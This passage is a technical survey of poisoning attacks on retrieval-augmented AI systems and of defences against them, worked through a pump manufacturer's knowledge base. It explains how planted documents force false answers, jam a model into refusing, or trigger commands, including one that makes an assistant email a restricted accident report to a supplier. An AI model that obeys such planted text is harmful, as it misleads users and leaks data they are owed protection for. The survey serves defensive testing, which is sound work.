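Zou and colleagues confirmed this with 21 million Wikipedia passages, where the attack still succeeded on 94–100% of the questions. Retrieving more chunks helps somewhat. If the system retrieved ten, at least five would be unpoisoned, and the success rate fell once the system retrieved more chunks than the attacker had planted.

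### One document instead of five

Five near-identical data sheets might be noticed, so *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to one document per question. Under this limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 52–69% of questions from the smallest of the three collections, across four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. The search still found the planted text 99% of the time, so most of the failed attacks did not meet the generation condition.

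Their own attack, CorruptRAG, changes the planted text to say that the correct answer is outdated, though many sources give it, and that the attacker's answer is the latest. A single document can therefore discredit all the legitimate ones retrieved with it. One version uses a language model to rewrite the claim as fluent prose. Across three collections and the four models, the two versions succeeded on 84–98% of questions. Retrieving 30 texts instead of five made little difference, probably because each additional legitimate text repeats the answer that the planted one has already labeled as outdated.

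This kind of claim is especially hard for the pump manufacturer to handle because new data sheets really do replace old ones. A model that ignored every notice of a revised pressure limit would also be dangerous.

Another attack divides the false answer between two documents. The first might state that the pump on line 5 has a limit of 16 bar, and the second that the pumps on lines 3 and 5 have the same limit. Neither document alone gives the limit for line 3, but a model that reads both will infer that it is 16 bar. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report success rates above 80% for this method. They tested models from 7 billion to a trillion parameters and found the larger ones more vulnerable, which makes sense because the attack relies on the model to draw the conclusion.

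### Documents that stop the system from answering

A supplier with a poor safety record may only need the assistant to answer questions about complaints by saying it has too little information. That reply looks normal and, unlike a false answer, contains no claim to check.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming, and they call the planted text a blocker document. The simplest blocker contains the question and an instruction to refuse. It stopped between 5% and 90% of the answers the system would otherwise have given, depending on the model and the wording of the refusal.

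Their main method starts with a document made up of the question and 50 meaningless tokens, with no instruction to the model. In each round, the attacker picks one token, tries 32 replacements, asks the system the question with each one, and keeps the version whose reply is most like a refusal. With six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the finished blocker documents stopped 28–73% of answers. The search retrieved them more than 97% of the time for the intended question and never for the other test questions, so users asking other questions would notice nothing.

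This method needs far more access than PoisonedRAG does. A blocker took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,100 trials, and the system has to index a new version of the document for each trial. Because the pump manufacturer indexes uploads once a night, a supplier testing one version at a time would need 14 years. The supplier could practise on a copy of the system, but only if he knew which model the company used, because blockers made for one of the six models stopped at most 19% of another's answers. Attacks made directly on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped one and three answers out of ten, respectively, but these results are too few to show much about larger models.

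Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to jam. A model trained to decline doubtful requests already tends to produce the kind of refusal that the attacker wants.

### Documents that wait for a trigger

The attacks so far target one question at a time. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, instead made a document that the search retrieves for any question containing a chosen word, such as a brand name, and ideally for no others. Simply repeating the word many times failed. They had to search for a string of tokens that minimizes the average of

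sim(p, q) − sim(p, q + trigger)

over a set of ordinary questions. If a document has a similarity of 0.2 to a question without the trigger and 0.8 to the same question with it, the difference is −0.6. A large negative average means that the document stays far from ordinary questions and close to triggered ones. To find good tokens, the attacker needs the parameters of the retriever or of one that behaves similarly.

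A command for the model follows this string, sometimes with additional optimized text to overcome the model's safety training. Chaudhari and colleagues tested the method with four small open models, using 25 questions for each trigger. The search missed the document for at most 11% of the questions. Commands to write something hostile about a brand or a person succeeded 80–96% of the time, compared with 0% without the attack.

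Their figures for refusals look similar, at 67–100%, but need to be compared with refusal rates before the attack. Gemma-7B already refused 57% of questions about Spotify before anyone planted a document, and the attack raised this only to 67%. Llama3-8B's refusals about Netflix rose much more, from 12% to 93%.

A command in a planted document can also make an assistant take actions. In 64% of tests, a planted document made Llama3-8B, which had access to an email function, send an email that nobody had requested. At the pump manufacturer, a supplier with permission to add documents could use this to obtain documents it isn't allowed to read. If a safety officer's question contained the trigger, the search could return both the supplier's document and the accident report. The permission filter would correctly allow this because the officer may read both, and the model could then email the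 report to the supplier.

### Poisoning a knowledge graph

GraphRAG-style systems answer from a knowledge graph instead of giving the model the retrieved passages unchanged. They first extract facts from the documents, such as "pump on line 3, has limit, 6 bar", and link them into a graph. They then group related facts into communities and write a summary of each.

This extraction step makes ordinary poisoned documents less effective. The copied question and bare instructions state no facts, so they add nothing to the graph. The false statement may enter the graph, but it tends to form a small cluster with few links to anything else, which the search ranks low.

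*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by building the false answer on a true fact. The planted text gives invented background, mentions the real answer with a date, and then describes later events that lead to the false answer. For line 3, it might describe a redesign and a new test certificate that raised the limit from 6 to 16 bar. The extraction software then attaches the false fact to the real pump, and the dates make it look current. A second version links several planted texts so that they support each other.

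| System and search mode | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | KEPo, separate texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 11% | 19% | 32% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40% | 54% | 72% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27% | 42% | 50% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33% | 58% | 65% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 46% | 52% | 62% |

These are average attack success rates over three collections. Global search ranks communities by their summaries, and a few planted sentences rarely change a summary much. Local search ranks individual facts, so a well-connected false fact has a better chance of being retrieved. Linking the planted texts raised KEPo's averages by only one or two percentage points. On one collection, KEPo did no better than CorruptRAG against GraphRAG's global search, and both had success rates near 10%.

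The choice of model made little difference. Chen and colleagues ran KEPo against LightRAG with Claude 4, Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and under local search the attack succeeded 57–76% of the time across all four. A graph can reduce the risk, but it would give little protection against an attacker who knew the system used one.

### What the architecture changes

Most of the poisoning tests above used a system that searches once and answers once. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, May 2026) compared this design with three others. All four used GPT-5-mini and were tested on 921 questions, each with one planted document and a correct source among the unpoisoned search results.

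In the agentic system, the model decides when to search and can search again in different words. MADAM-RAG gives each of ten retrieved documents to a separate copy of the model, and the copies then debate. The recursive system collects all the passages from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600 passages, and the model writes code to sort through them.

| Architecture | Correct answers without an attack | Success of a plain false passage, once retrieved | Success of CorruptRAG |
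|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The last two columns count only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The plain system's 81.9% shows that GPT-5-mini, a newer small model, is still vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues measured 95% for the same version of CorruptRAG with the older GPT-4o-mini, although they retrieved five texts instead of ten and used different questions. GPT-5-mini is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so these results are only a rough guide to how those models would fare.

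Letting the model search again nearly halved CorruptRAG's success but raised the median answer time from 6.4 to 11 seconds. The recursive system did best but took 80 seconds. Part of its advantage may come from dilution, because the planted text was one of about 2,600 passages instead of one of ten. Korn's experiment can't separate this effect from better reasoning. MADAM-RAG gave no definite answer to 41% of questions even without an attack, but Korn had rebuilt it with a different model, so its results may not reflect how the original performs.

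Korn also measured how much each of the two conditions contributed. In the plain system, CorruptRAG succeeded on 83.0% of all questions and an ordinary false passage on 32.8%, a gap of 50.2 percentage points. On the questions where the search retrieved both kinds of text, the gap was still 32.2 points, which must come from the wording. The remaining 18 points came from better retrieval, since the search found CorruptRAG's text almost every time and the ordinary passage only about 61.5% of the time. In the agentic system, wording accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points. When that system gave the wrong answer, it repeated the attacker's claims about outdated sources in 63% of cases, compared with 34% for the plain system. More searching protects well against a stray error in the files, but much less against a text written to discredit the other texts.

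### What a reranker changes

A reranker processes the question and a candidate chunk together, so it can detect when a copied question doesn't fit the text after it. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained two rerankers on ordinary questions, with no examples of attacks. The search fetched 100 candidates. The software then added the question to each one, which removed the advantage of having copied it, and the reranker chose five to pass to the model.

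The table gives attack success rates when an attacker plants five documents per question and Llama3-8B generates the answers. P²A and P³A are new attacks that Yang and colleagues designed with rerankers in mind.

| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent version | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
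| P²A | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| P³A | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

Rerankers, which many systems already have, are impressively effective against the older attacks, but those attacks date from before anyone was trying to get past a reranker. In P²A, the attacker needs no access to the system and has a language model write a coherent, confident paragraph that stays on the question. P³A also changes about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score, which requires access to that reranker or a similar one. With only one planted document, P³A still succeeded on 58.6% of questions from this collection and 31.6% from another.

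These tests used small generators, and even without an attack the system answered only 33% of the questions correctly, or 37% with the MiniLM reranker. The comparison between attacks is therefore more useful than the absolute percentages. Testing only attacks that ignore the reranker will make a system look safer than it is.

### From the laboratory to a real system

Chaudhari and colleagues also tried their attack on a released product, NVIDIA's ChatRTX, which answers questions from the files on a user's own computer. They didn't know how its retriever worked, so they prepared the documents with a different one. In the first test, they added one document to the collection of gaming articles that comes with the program. When a question mentioned Xbox, the planted text ranked first and the model wrote a hostile answer. In the second test, they used a collection of Enron emails and the trigger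 word "credit". The model printed all the retrieved text, including the emails.

They reported the attack to NVIDIA. They had demonstrated it on their own machine, which shows that a shipped product was vulnerable but not that criminals were exploiting it. A real attacker would first have to get the file onto the victim's computer, for example as an email attachment or a download. If a system reads the web, an attacker could instead put poisoned text on a public page. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

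Several laboratory assumptions make the attacks easier than they would be at the pump manufacturer. Most of the attacks assume that the attacker knows the exact wording of the question. Employees ask about a pressure limit in many ways, although questions from standard forms and built-in prompts are more predictable. PoisonedRAG still usually succeeded when Zou and colleagues reworded the questions, with success rates falling from 97%, 99% and 91% to 87%, 93% and 79%.

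CorruptRAG also requires the attacker to know the correct answer. Anyone with an account can ask the assistant for it, but a supplier who can only upload files may have to guess.

The test questions mostly have one short answer, such as a name or a number. Korn found that questions with short answers tended to be vulnerable in all four architectures, while those with longer answers in several parts were less likely to be. A pressure limit is a short answer, so it would tend to be vulnerable. Instructions for isolating a pump before opening it would be harder to replace, though one wrong step could hurt someone.

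The planted texts in these tests are also short and enter the index whole. A company's ingestion software would split a supplier's data sheet into chunks, and the false sentence may end up in the same half-page chunk as dimensions and delivery terms, making that chunk less similar to the question. A careful attacker would avoid this by uploading a page that covers only the false claim.

Other assumptions understate what an attacker can do. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG never test their texts on the target system, but an attacker who supplies documents and also has an account on that system could do so after every upload.

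## Filtering out poisoned documents

The pump manufacturer can stop the supplier's false data sheet when it arrives, or let it into the knowledge base and try to filter it out of the results whenever somebody asks about line 3. Stopping it on arrival takes one correct decision, while filtering the results takes a correct decision for every question. Researchers have mostly worked on filtering the results. Xu and colleagues count 12 studies of defences that act during retrieval, 21 of defences that act after it, and four of defences that protect the collection itself. Two of those four studies cover methods that trace a bad answer to its source after the system has given it.

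### Who may add documents

The company could give suppliers a staging folder that the search can't read, instead of indexing every upload overnight. Only the ingestion software's account could write to the knowledge base, and it would take a file from staging once the file passed a set of checks.

A list of approved sources keeps strangers out, but this attacker is an approved supplier. The list is more useful if it also limits the subjects each source can cover. For example, a valve supplier's documents could count as evidence about its valves, while only the engineering department's documents count as evidence about a pump's pressure limit. The software can enforce this crudely by sending an engineer any supplier document that mentions a production line or a pump number. This check will also flag many harmless delivery notes, and it will miss documents that describe the pump without its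 number. Limiting subjects also helps with honest mistakes, because the software would no longer treat an old sales presentation as evidence alongside the manual.

### Provenance records and signatures

For each file, the ingestion software should record who uploaded it, when and from which folder, who approved it, and which version it replaces. It should also store the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. If an engineer later finds a false figure in one data sheet, the company can use these records to withdraw every other file from the same supplier.

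A digital signature adds evidence of origin. The supplier's software signs the file's hash with a private key, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the pressure limit in the file is right, and a dishonest supplier's signature would also be valid.

The supplier's signature covers the whole file, so it can't verify a single chunk once the file is split. The ingestion software can check that signature and then sign each chunk itself, along with its embedding, source, version and access groups. The signing key has to stay off the database server. Before building a prompt, the application checks the signatures on the ten retrieved chunks and drops any that fail. An intruder with write access to the database could still delete chunks, but any chunk they added or altered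 would fail the check. An outdated chunk would still have a valid signature, so the application also needs a list of withdrawn versions.

There is little research on this stage to guide a choice of product. Xu and colleagues' survey includes two studies on controlling provenance. D-RAG decentralizes provenance records and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers extends cryptographic provenance from the evidence to the answer.

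### Quarantine, hidden text and instructions

Documents from outside can wait in quarantine until somebody approves them. Nobody has time to read every upload closely, so the software should pick out the claims worth checking. For example, if the knowledge base gives a pressure limit of 6 bar for line 3 and a new data sheet gives 16 bar, an engineer should see both figures before the new sheet is added. The engineer can also catch a planted text claiming that the correct figure is outdated by checking whether anyone revised it.

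A file can contain text that the software extracts but a reviewer may not see, such as white letters on a white background, tiny type, text outside the visible page or invisible characters. Xu and colleagues list PhantomText, a toolkit that targets document-loading software with hidden text. To find such text, the company can convert each page to an image, run text recognition on it and compare the result with the extracted text. Words that appear only in the extracted text need checking, although poor recognition of tables and drawings will cause some false alarms.

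A scan for instructions is harder to get right in this company because its manuals consist largely of instructions. A narrower scan can look for text addressed to an AI system, such as text that mentions prompts or earlier instructions. It may catch a planted command, but it won't catch a false statement about a pressure limit.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose attackers have planted 100 poisoned chunks among the company's 1,000,000. The company scans them all with a filter that catches 95% of poisoned chunks and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones.

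| | Chunks | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 95 |
| Sound | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 336 hours, more than eight working weeks, to find the 95 poisoned chunks. If the filter automatically deleted every chunk it flagged, the company would lose 1% of its archive. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 sound chunks.

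Scanning fewer chunks reduces false alarms. If all 100 poisoned chunks are among 5,000 that came from suppliers, running the same filter on only those 5,000 produces 95 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so 66% of the alarms are correct. The company can narrow the scan this way only if it has recorded where each chunk came from.

The proportion of poisoned chunks is different when the filter checks search results. A question that an attacker has targeted may retrieve five poisoned chunks out of ten, while nearly every other question retrieves none. If the filter wrongly removes 1% of sound chunks, independently of each other, about 10% of ordinary questions will lose at least one of their ten chunks. If it wrongly removes 10%, about 65% will.

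### Checks for odd wording

Some attacks plant strings of meaningless tokens, which a filter can detect by their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives each token a probability p given the tokens before it, then for a text of n tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p over all n tokens)

If every token in a text had a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20; at 1/5,000, it would be 5,000. The operator measures the perplexity of some clean documents and sets a limit that nearly all of them stay under.

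A perplexity filter can also miss false passages that are fluently written. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) compared ten filters on the same search results. The perplexity filter missed all the published PoisonedRAG passages for one collection of questions. It took about half a second per question on an ordinary processor.

RAGuard, a filter that shares its name with two unrelated projects, splits each passage in half and compares how predictable the halves are, because they may differ if the passage is a copied question followed by a false statement. It also flags passages that are unusually similar to the question. RAGuard works better than filtering by perplexity alone as long as the attacker copies the question.

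### Clusters of similar passages

An attacker who plants five passages for one question often produces five variations on the same text. *TrustRAG* (2025) describes a defence that looks for this similarity. It sorts the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two groups with a standard method called K-means, which repeats two steps:

1. Assign each passage to the nearer of two centre points.
2. Move each centre to the average position of its passages.

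The software regroups the passages until the groups no longer change, then treats an unusually tight group as suspicious. In a second stage, the language model compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training.

Clustering can't find a lone planted document, because there is no similar document to group it with. Clustering can also remove sound passages that happen to be similar. A company may have six revisions of one manual with nearly the same wording, and the filter could mistake them for an attack. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's first stage used the same fixed thresholds on two collections and removed 1.4% of sound passages from the medical one but 66.5% from the financial one.

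The second stage is of little use for private facts. A model may know from its training who wrote a famous novel, but it has no independent knowledge of the pressure limit on line 3.

### Answering from each passage and voting

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, a defence that asks the model the same question separately for each retrieved passage, or for each small group of passages, and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it, but it can't affect how the model uses the other passages.

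The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose the search returns ten passages about line 3, the true limit is 6 bar, and every poisoned passage gives it as 16 bar. A passage that doesn't contain the limit doesn't count toward the vote.

| Poisoned passages | Sound passages with the answer | Sound passages without it | Votes for 6 and 16 bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 to 3 | Correct |
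| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 to 3 | Correct, by one vote |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 to 3 | Wrong |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 to 6 | Wrong |

In the third row, poisoned passages are a minority of the list but still determine the system's answer, because most of the sound passages don't contain the correct one. This could easily happen at the pump manufacturer, where a pressure limit may appear in only one manual and one data sheet.

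The vote comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the attacker writes. Count only the votes from sound passages, and let a be the number for the leading answer, b the number for the runner-up and k′ the number of poisoned passages. The leading answer is certain to win if

a − b > k′

The seven sound passages all vote for the same answer, and this lead of seven is large enough to withstand three poisoned passages. If two of the sound passages gave 16 bar because they described a different pump, the lead would be 5 − 2 = 3. The attacker's three votes could then force a tie, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

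Free-text answers are harder to count, because "6 bar" and "the limit is six bar" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG's main version therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those whose count reaches a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from only those keywords. This is less strict than a vote. If the threshold is three answers, both "6 bar" and "16 bar" reach it under the attack in the first row of the table, and the model has to choose between them.

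To certify an answer under this version, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords will always survive, which can never survive, and which may or may not survive depending on the attacker. They run the model on every combination of keywords the attacker could produce and take the worst result. If more than about 15 keywords depend on the attacker, they assume no protection.

### What a certified guarantee assumes

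Unlike an experiment, a certificate can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it applies only if certain conditions hold. The search results must contain no more than a stated number of poisoned passages, however the attacker got them there. Enough sound passages must also be retrieved and contain the right answer, and the model must extract it correctly from each.

The calculation also needs the correct answer and a set of passages known to be sound. An operator can therefore use it to measure the share of test questions on which a system would withstand poisoning, but not to check whether the answer to a live question is safe.

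On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. Xiang and colleagues could certify that 38% would still be answered correctly with one poisoned passage in ten, the case they concentrated on. For the other 33% there was no proof either way, and many of those answers may survive a real attack. In their experiments with known attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

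### Looking for passages that agree

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also have the model answer from each passage separately, but they use the answers to decide which passages to keep:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, and the software drops passages that yield "I don't know".
2. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The software draws a graph in which each passage is a node and each contradiction is a link.
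4. It finds the largest set of passages with no links between them. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
5. The model reads the full text of that set and writes the answer.

If passages 1, 2 and 4 lead to "6 bar" and passages 3 and 5 lead to "16 bar", the largest set without a contradiction is 1, 2 and 4. Checking every possible set takes milliseconds for up to 20 passages. For longer lists, the method draws small random samples of passages and compares the resulting answers.

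ReliabilityRAG loses less detail than a keyword-based method because the model gets whole passages at the end. With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, it scored 80 out of 100 for writing short biographies without an attack, compared with 61 for RobustRAG and 81 for a system with no defence. On short factual questions, it answered 66% correctly without an attack. A planted instruction in one passage reduced this to 60% if the passage ranked first and 65% if it ranked last. The undefended system fell from 67% to 31% in the first case and 41% in the second.

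Preferring high-ranked passages makes sense for web search, the setting Shen and colleagues had in mind, because search companies have spent decades making it hard for bad pages to reach the top. In a vector database, a planted passage that contains a copy of the question may well rank first. A company should replace the rank with its own order of trust, for example by placing engineering documents above supplier documents. The method can also use explicit reliability scores.

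ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is weaker than that of a vote count because it depends on a contradiction checker that makes mistakes. With a perfect checker, the method would keep all the sound passages and no others whenever the sound ones were a majority. With an imperfect checker, the proof allows at most a fifth of the passages to be poisoned and limits how often the checker can report a false contradiction or miss a real one. For eight sound passages and two poisoned ones, the checker would have to report a false contradiction in fewer than one in 16 pairs of sound answers. The proof also applies only when the list of passages is long enough, so for ten passages the experiments are better evidence.

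### Measuring distance from the majority

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares passages without generating an answer for each. It runs the question through a separate, openly available model, first alone and then with each passage added. It records how each passage changes the model's internal numbers and subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then looks for passages whose remaining change is far from the majority's.

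RAGSentinel uses the geometric median as the centre of the majority. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, and on a line it is the ordinary median. If seven sound passages are at position 1 and three poisoned ones are at 11, the average is 4 but the median is 1, so the poisoned passages stand out. If six of the ten are poisoned, the median is 11 and the filter removes the sound ones. RAGSentinel also checks how far each passage is from its nearest neighbours, then passes on at most half the list.

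Quan and colleagues compared defences when one of ten passages was poisoned. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on two collections of questions. Natural Questions has questions that people typed into a search engine, and HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several passages.

| Defence | Correct without an attack, Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Attack success rate, same order | Seconds per question, Natural Questions |
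|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71%, 73% | 40%, 60% | 0.49 |
| RobustRAG | 64%, 57% | 11%, 30% | 3.15 |
| TrustRAG | 76%, 68% | 18%, 17% | 2.80 |
| RAGSentinel | 69%, 68% | 4%, 9% | 0.99 |

RAGSentinel looks best here, but it reduces accuracy by varying amounts. With Llama 3.1 8B on a third collection, it lowered the share of correct answers from 86% to 72% when there was no attack. The attack success rate stayed below 14% when two in ten passages were poisoned, but with four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

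The guarantee given by Quan and colleagues holds only if sound passages outnumber poisoned ones, stay close together and are clearly separated from every poisoned passage. They don't claim that every false statement produces this separation. For example, a data sheet that looks genuine but has 16 in place of 6 could be hard to separate from sound passages.

### Several checks in a row

*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. It groups 50 retrieved passages with a different embedding model and keeps the largest group. It then drops any passage whose opening words mostly repeat the question. Finally, a language model can answer the question from memory and reject passages that strongly contradict its answer, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update.

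With GPT-3.5 and five planted passages per question, the first two checks reduced the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA. Under attack, the system answered 74% of questions correctly on Natural Questions and 58% on HotpotQA, compared with 76% and 74% without an attack. The two checks took only 12 milliseconds.

Most of the improvement on Natural Questions came from the check for a copied question, which reduced attack success to 4% by itself. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead, nearly all the planted passages still reached the top 50, and the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Adding the language model's check lowered this to 15% but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question.

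That last check would rarely help with the pump's pressure limit. Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after the model's training, and it gave no verdict on any of them. This did no damage, because TRIS keeps a passage when the model is unsure. The grouping step is also limited by the number of retrieved passages. With only five, the defence failed and attacks succeeded 85–93% of the time.

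The same study shows how much a defence's measured performance can depend on its settings. In one test on HotpotQA, RobustRAG answered 5% of questions correctly under attack. In a smaller test with a better threshold, it answered 67% correctly and the attack succeeded 3% of the time. Even the simplified version of RobustRAG that Munir and colleagues used needed 31 to 36 model calls per question.

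### Divide and Doubt

Few of the defences in Xu and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to April 2026, were tested against attackers who knew how the defence worked. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on filters that look for similar or conflicting passages. The attacker plants five passages. Four support the same false answer in different styles and with different arguments. The fifth casts doubt on the kind of evidence that supports the correct answer, without naming that answer. The attacker gets no feedback from the defence or the model that answers.

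Chen and colleagues tested eight defences with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates on 100 HotpotQA questions, averaged over the three models. An attack counted as successful only if the answer included the false claim and left out the correct one.

| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | 91% |
| InstructRAG | The model explains which passages are useful | 79% | 81% |
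| TrustRAG | Clustering, then the model's own knowledge | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | Clustering and conflict checks | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard | Uneven wording and similarity to the question | 6% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | Separate answers, combined by keywords | 68% | 70% |
| Astute RAG | Comparison with the model's own knowledge | 48% | 63% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Largest consistent set | 93% | 92% |
| RAGDefender | Grouping and removal of similar passages | 92% | 91% |

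The attack weakened the filters that had worked best. PoisonedRAG's five passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with each other, while the new ones had 0.71, which made them much harder to recognize as a group. When Chen and colleagues left out the step that limits shared wording, the share of planted passages that survived a clustering filter fell from 90.5% to 42.9%. TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG still blocked most of the attacks, but the study doesn't report how many questions they answer correctly without an attack, so their effect on normal accuracy is unknown.

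The poor results for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG are consistent with their guarantees, which assume that most of the retrieved passages are sound. The attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so poisoned passages could fill the whole list. In a related run, the search returned 98% of the planted passages. The test shows how easily an attacker can break the majority assumption when the list is short.

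A company can use its provenance records to help restore the assumption. If the search may return at most one chunk from any supplier, five planted data sheets from the same supplier can take only one of the ten places in the results. Documents from the engineering department would need no such limit. A supplier could get around the rule by using several accounts, so the company has to apply the limit to each verified firm rather than each login.

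### Shortcuts in the tests

PoisonedRAG copies the question into every passage it plants, so a filter can do well in a test by detecting the copied question, even if it can't detect false content. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published defence evaluations in October 2026. Eight verifiably used passages with the question copied in, and five had another giveaway, such as repeated text or an unusual length. Twelve did not report how often the defence wrongly flagged sound passages at the threshold it would use in practice.

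They then deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's published passages and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of the passages. In the table, about half of the ten passages for each question are poisoned. Where two percentages are joined by "then", the first is for passages with the copied question and the second is for passages without it.

| Filter | Poisoned passages missed | Sound passages wrongly removed | Milliseconds per question |
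|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100%, then 100% | 0.5%, then 0.5% | 503 |
| RAGuard | 19%, then 76% | 6.5%, then 6.1% | 487 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0%, then 7% | 15%, then 15% | 125 |
| RAGDefender | 5%, then 17% | 2.5%, then 12% | 19 |
| Duplicate check | 68%, then 99% | 0.5%, then 0.9% | 0.4 |
| Contradiction graph, as in ReliabilityRAG | 94%, then 87% | 46%, then 39% | 7,258 |
| Search for the copied question only | 0%, then 88% | 2.5%, then 2.3% | Not reported |

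The test in the last row takes only a few lines of code, yet it beat RAGuard on the original passages. Kumar and Sahaym reconstructed most of these filters themselves, and the contradiction graph was again tested with far more poisoned documents than its proof allows.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender kept more of their accuracy because they look for groups of similar passages, and PoisonedRAG's passages resemble each other even without the copied question. But when Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's published code on the five top-ranked passages, it removed all five for 84 of 100 questions. This stops the attack but leaves the model without a source. The model may still be able to answer a question about Wikipedia from its training, but it would have to refuse or guess when asked about the pump on line 3.

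### Thresholds that don't carry over

A filter usually gives each passage a suspicion score and removes passages that score above a threshold. Researchers often report the filter's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A filter with a high AUROC can still let almost all the poisoned passages through if the threshold is too high.

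Kumar and Sahaym built a filter that, on medical texts, had learned to detect planted passages by their short length. When they padded the passages to a normal length with shuffled words, the filter's AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at its existing threshold. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false alarms, it missed 32.1%. The same padding made TrustRAG's first stage miss 82.7% of planted passages, when it had previously missed none. An attacker who tuned passages against Kumar and Sahaym's filter, with up to 500 attempts for each, got 97.7% of them through.

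A filter's threshold can fail on a different dataset even when the attack stays the same. In Chen and colleagues' tests, PoisonedRAG succeeded against RAGuard an average of 6% of the time on HotpotQA, but 58% of the time on Natural Questions. A company that buys a filter with a threshold set on encyclopedia articles has little reason to expect the same results on its own documents, such as pump manuals.

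The right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If missing a poisoned passage is r times as harmful as removing a sound one, the standard rule is to remove a passage when its probability of being poisoned is at least 1/(1 + r). With r = 20, that means removing passages with a probability of 4.8% or more. The rule works only if the filter's probabilities are accurate, and after the padding they were badly wrong.

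### How to test a filter before trusting it

The pump manufacturer should test on a copy of its own system, with its real documents and several hundred questions from its logs. It can plant false limits for some machines and proceed as follows:

1. Make several versions of each planted passage. One should include the copied question and one should leave it out. Others should match the length of ordinary chunks, or copy a real data sheet and change only the number. Some questions should have one planted passage, and others enough to fill the results.
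2. Check that each version still reaches the search results and still contains the false claim. A passage that the search no longer finds hasn't evaded the filter.
3. Set the threshold on one group of questions and leave it alone. Then measure missed poison and wrongly removed sound passages on different questions and on a different type of document.
4. Run the same test with trivial filters that check only the passage's length or look for a copied question. If they do as well as the product, the test can't show that the product detects anything more.
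5. Measure correct answers without an attack, correct answers under attack, and the delay for each question. Count empty results and refusals separately.
6. Include real revisions, such as a new data sheet that lowers a limit. A filter that removes them could leave a dangerous old figure in use.
7. Give somebody a description of the filter and a few days to get past it.

The test sample has to be large enough to support the conclusion. If a filter misses none of 40 independent planted passages, its true miss rate could still be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 passages, that upper limit falls to about 3%. Clean chunks are easier to collect, and the company should run at least 10,000 of them through the filter, because even that many would produce only about ten alarms at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

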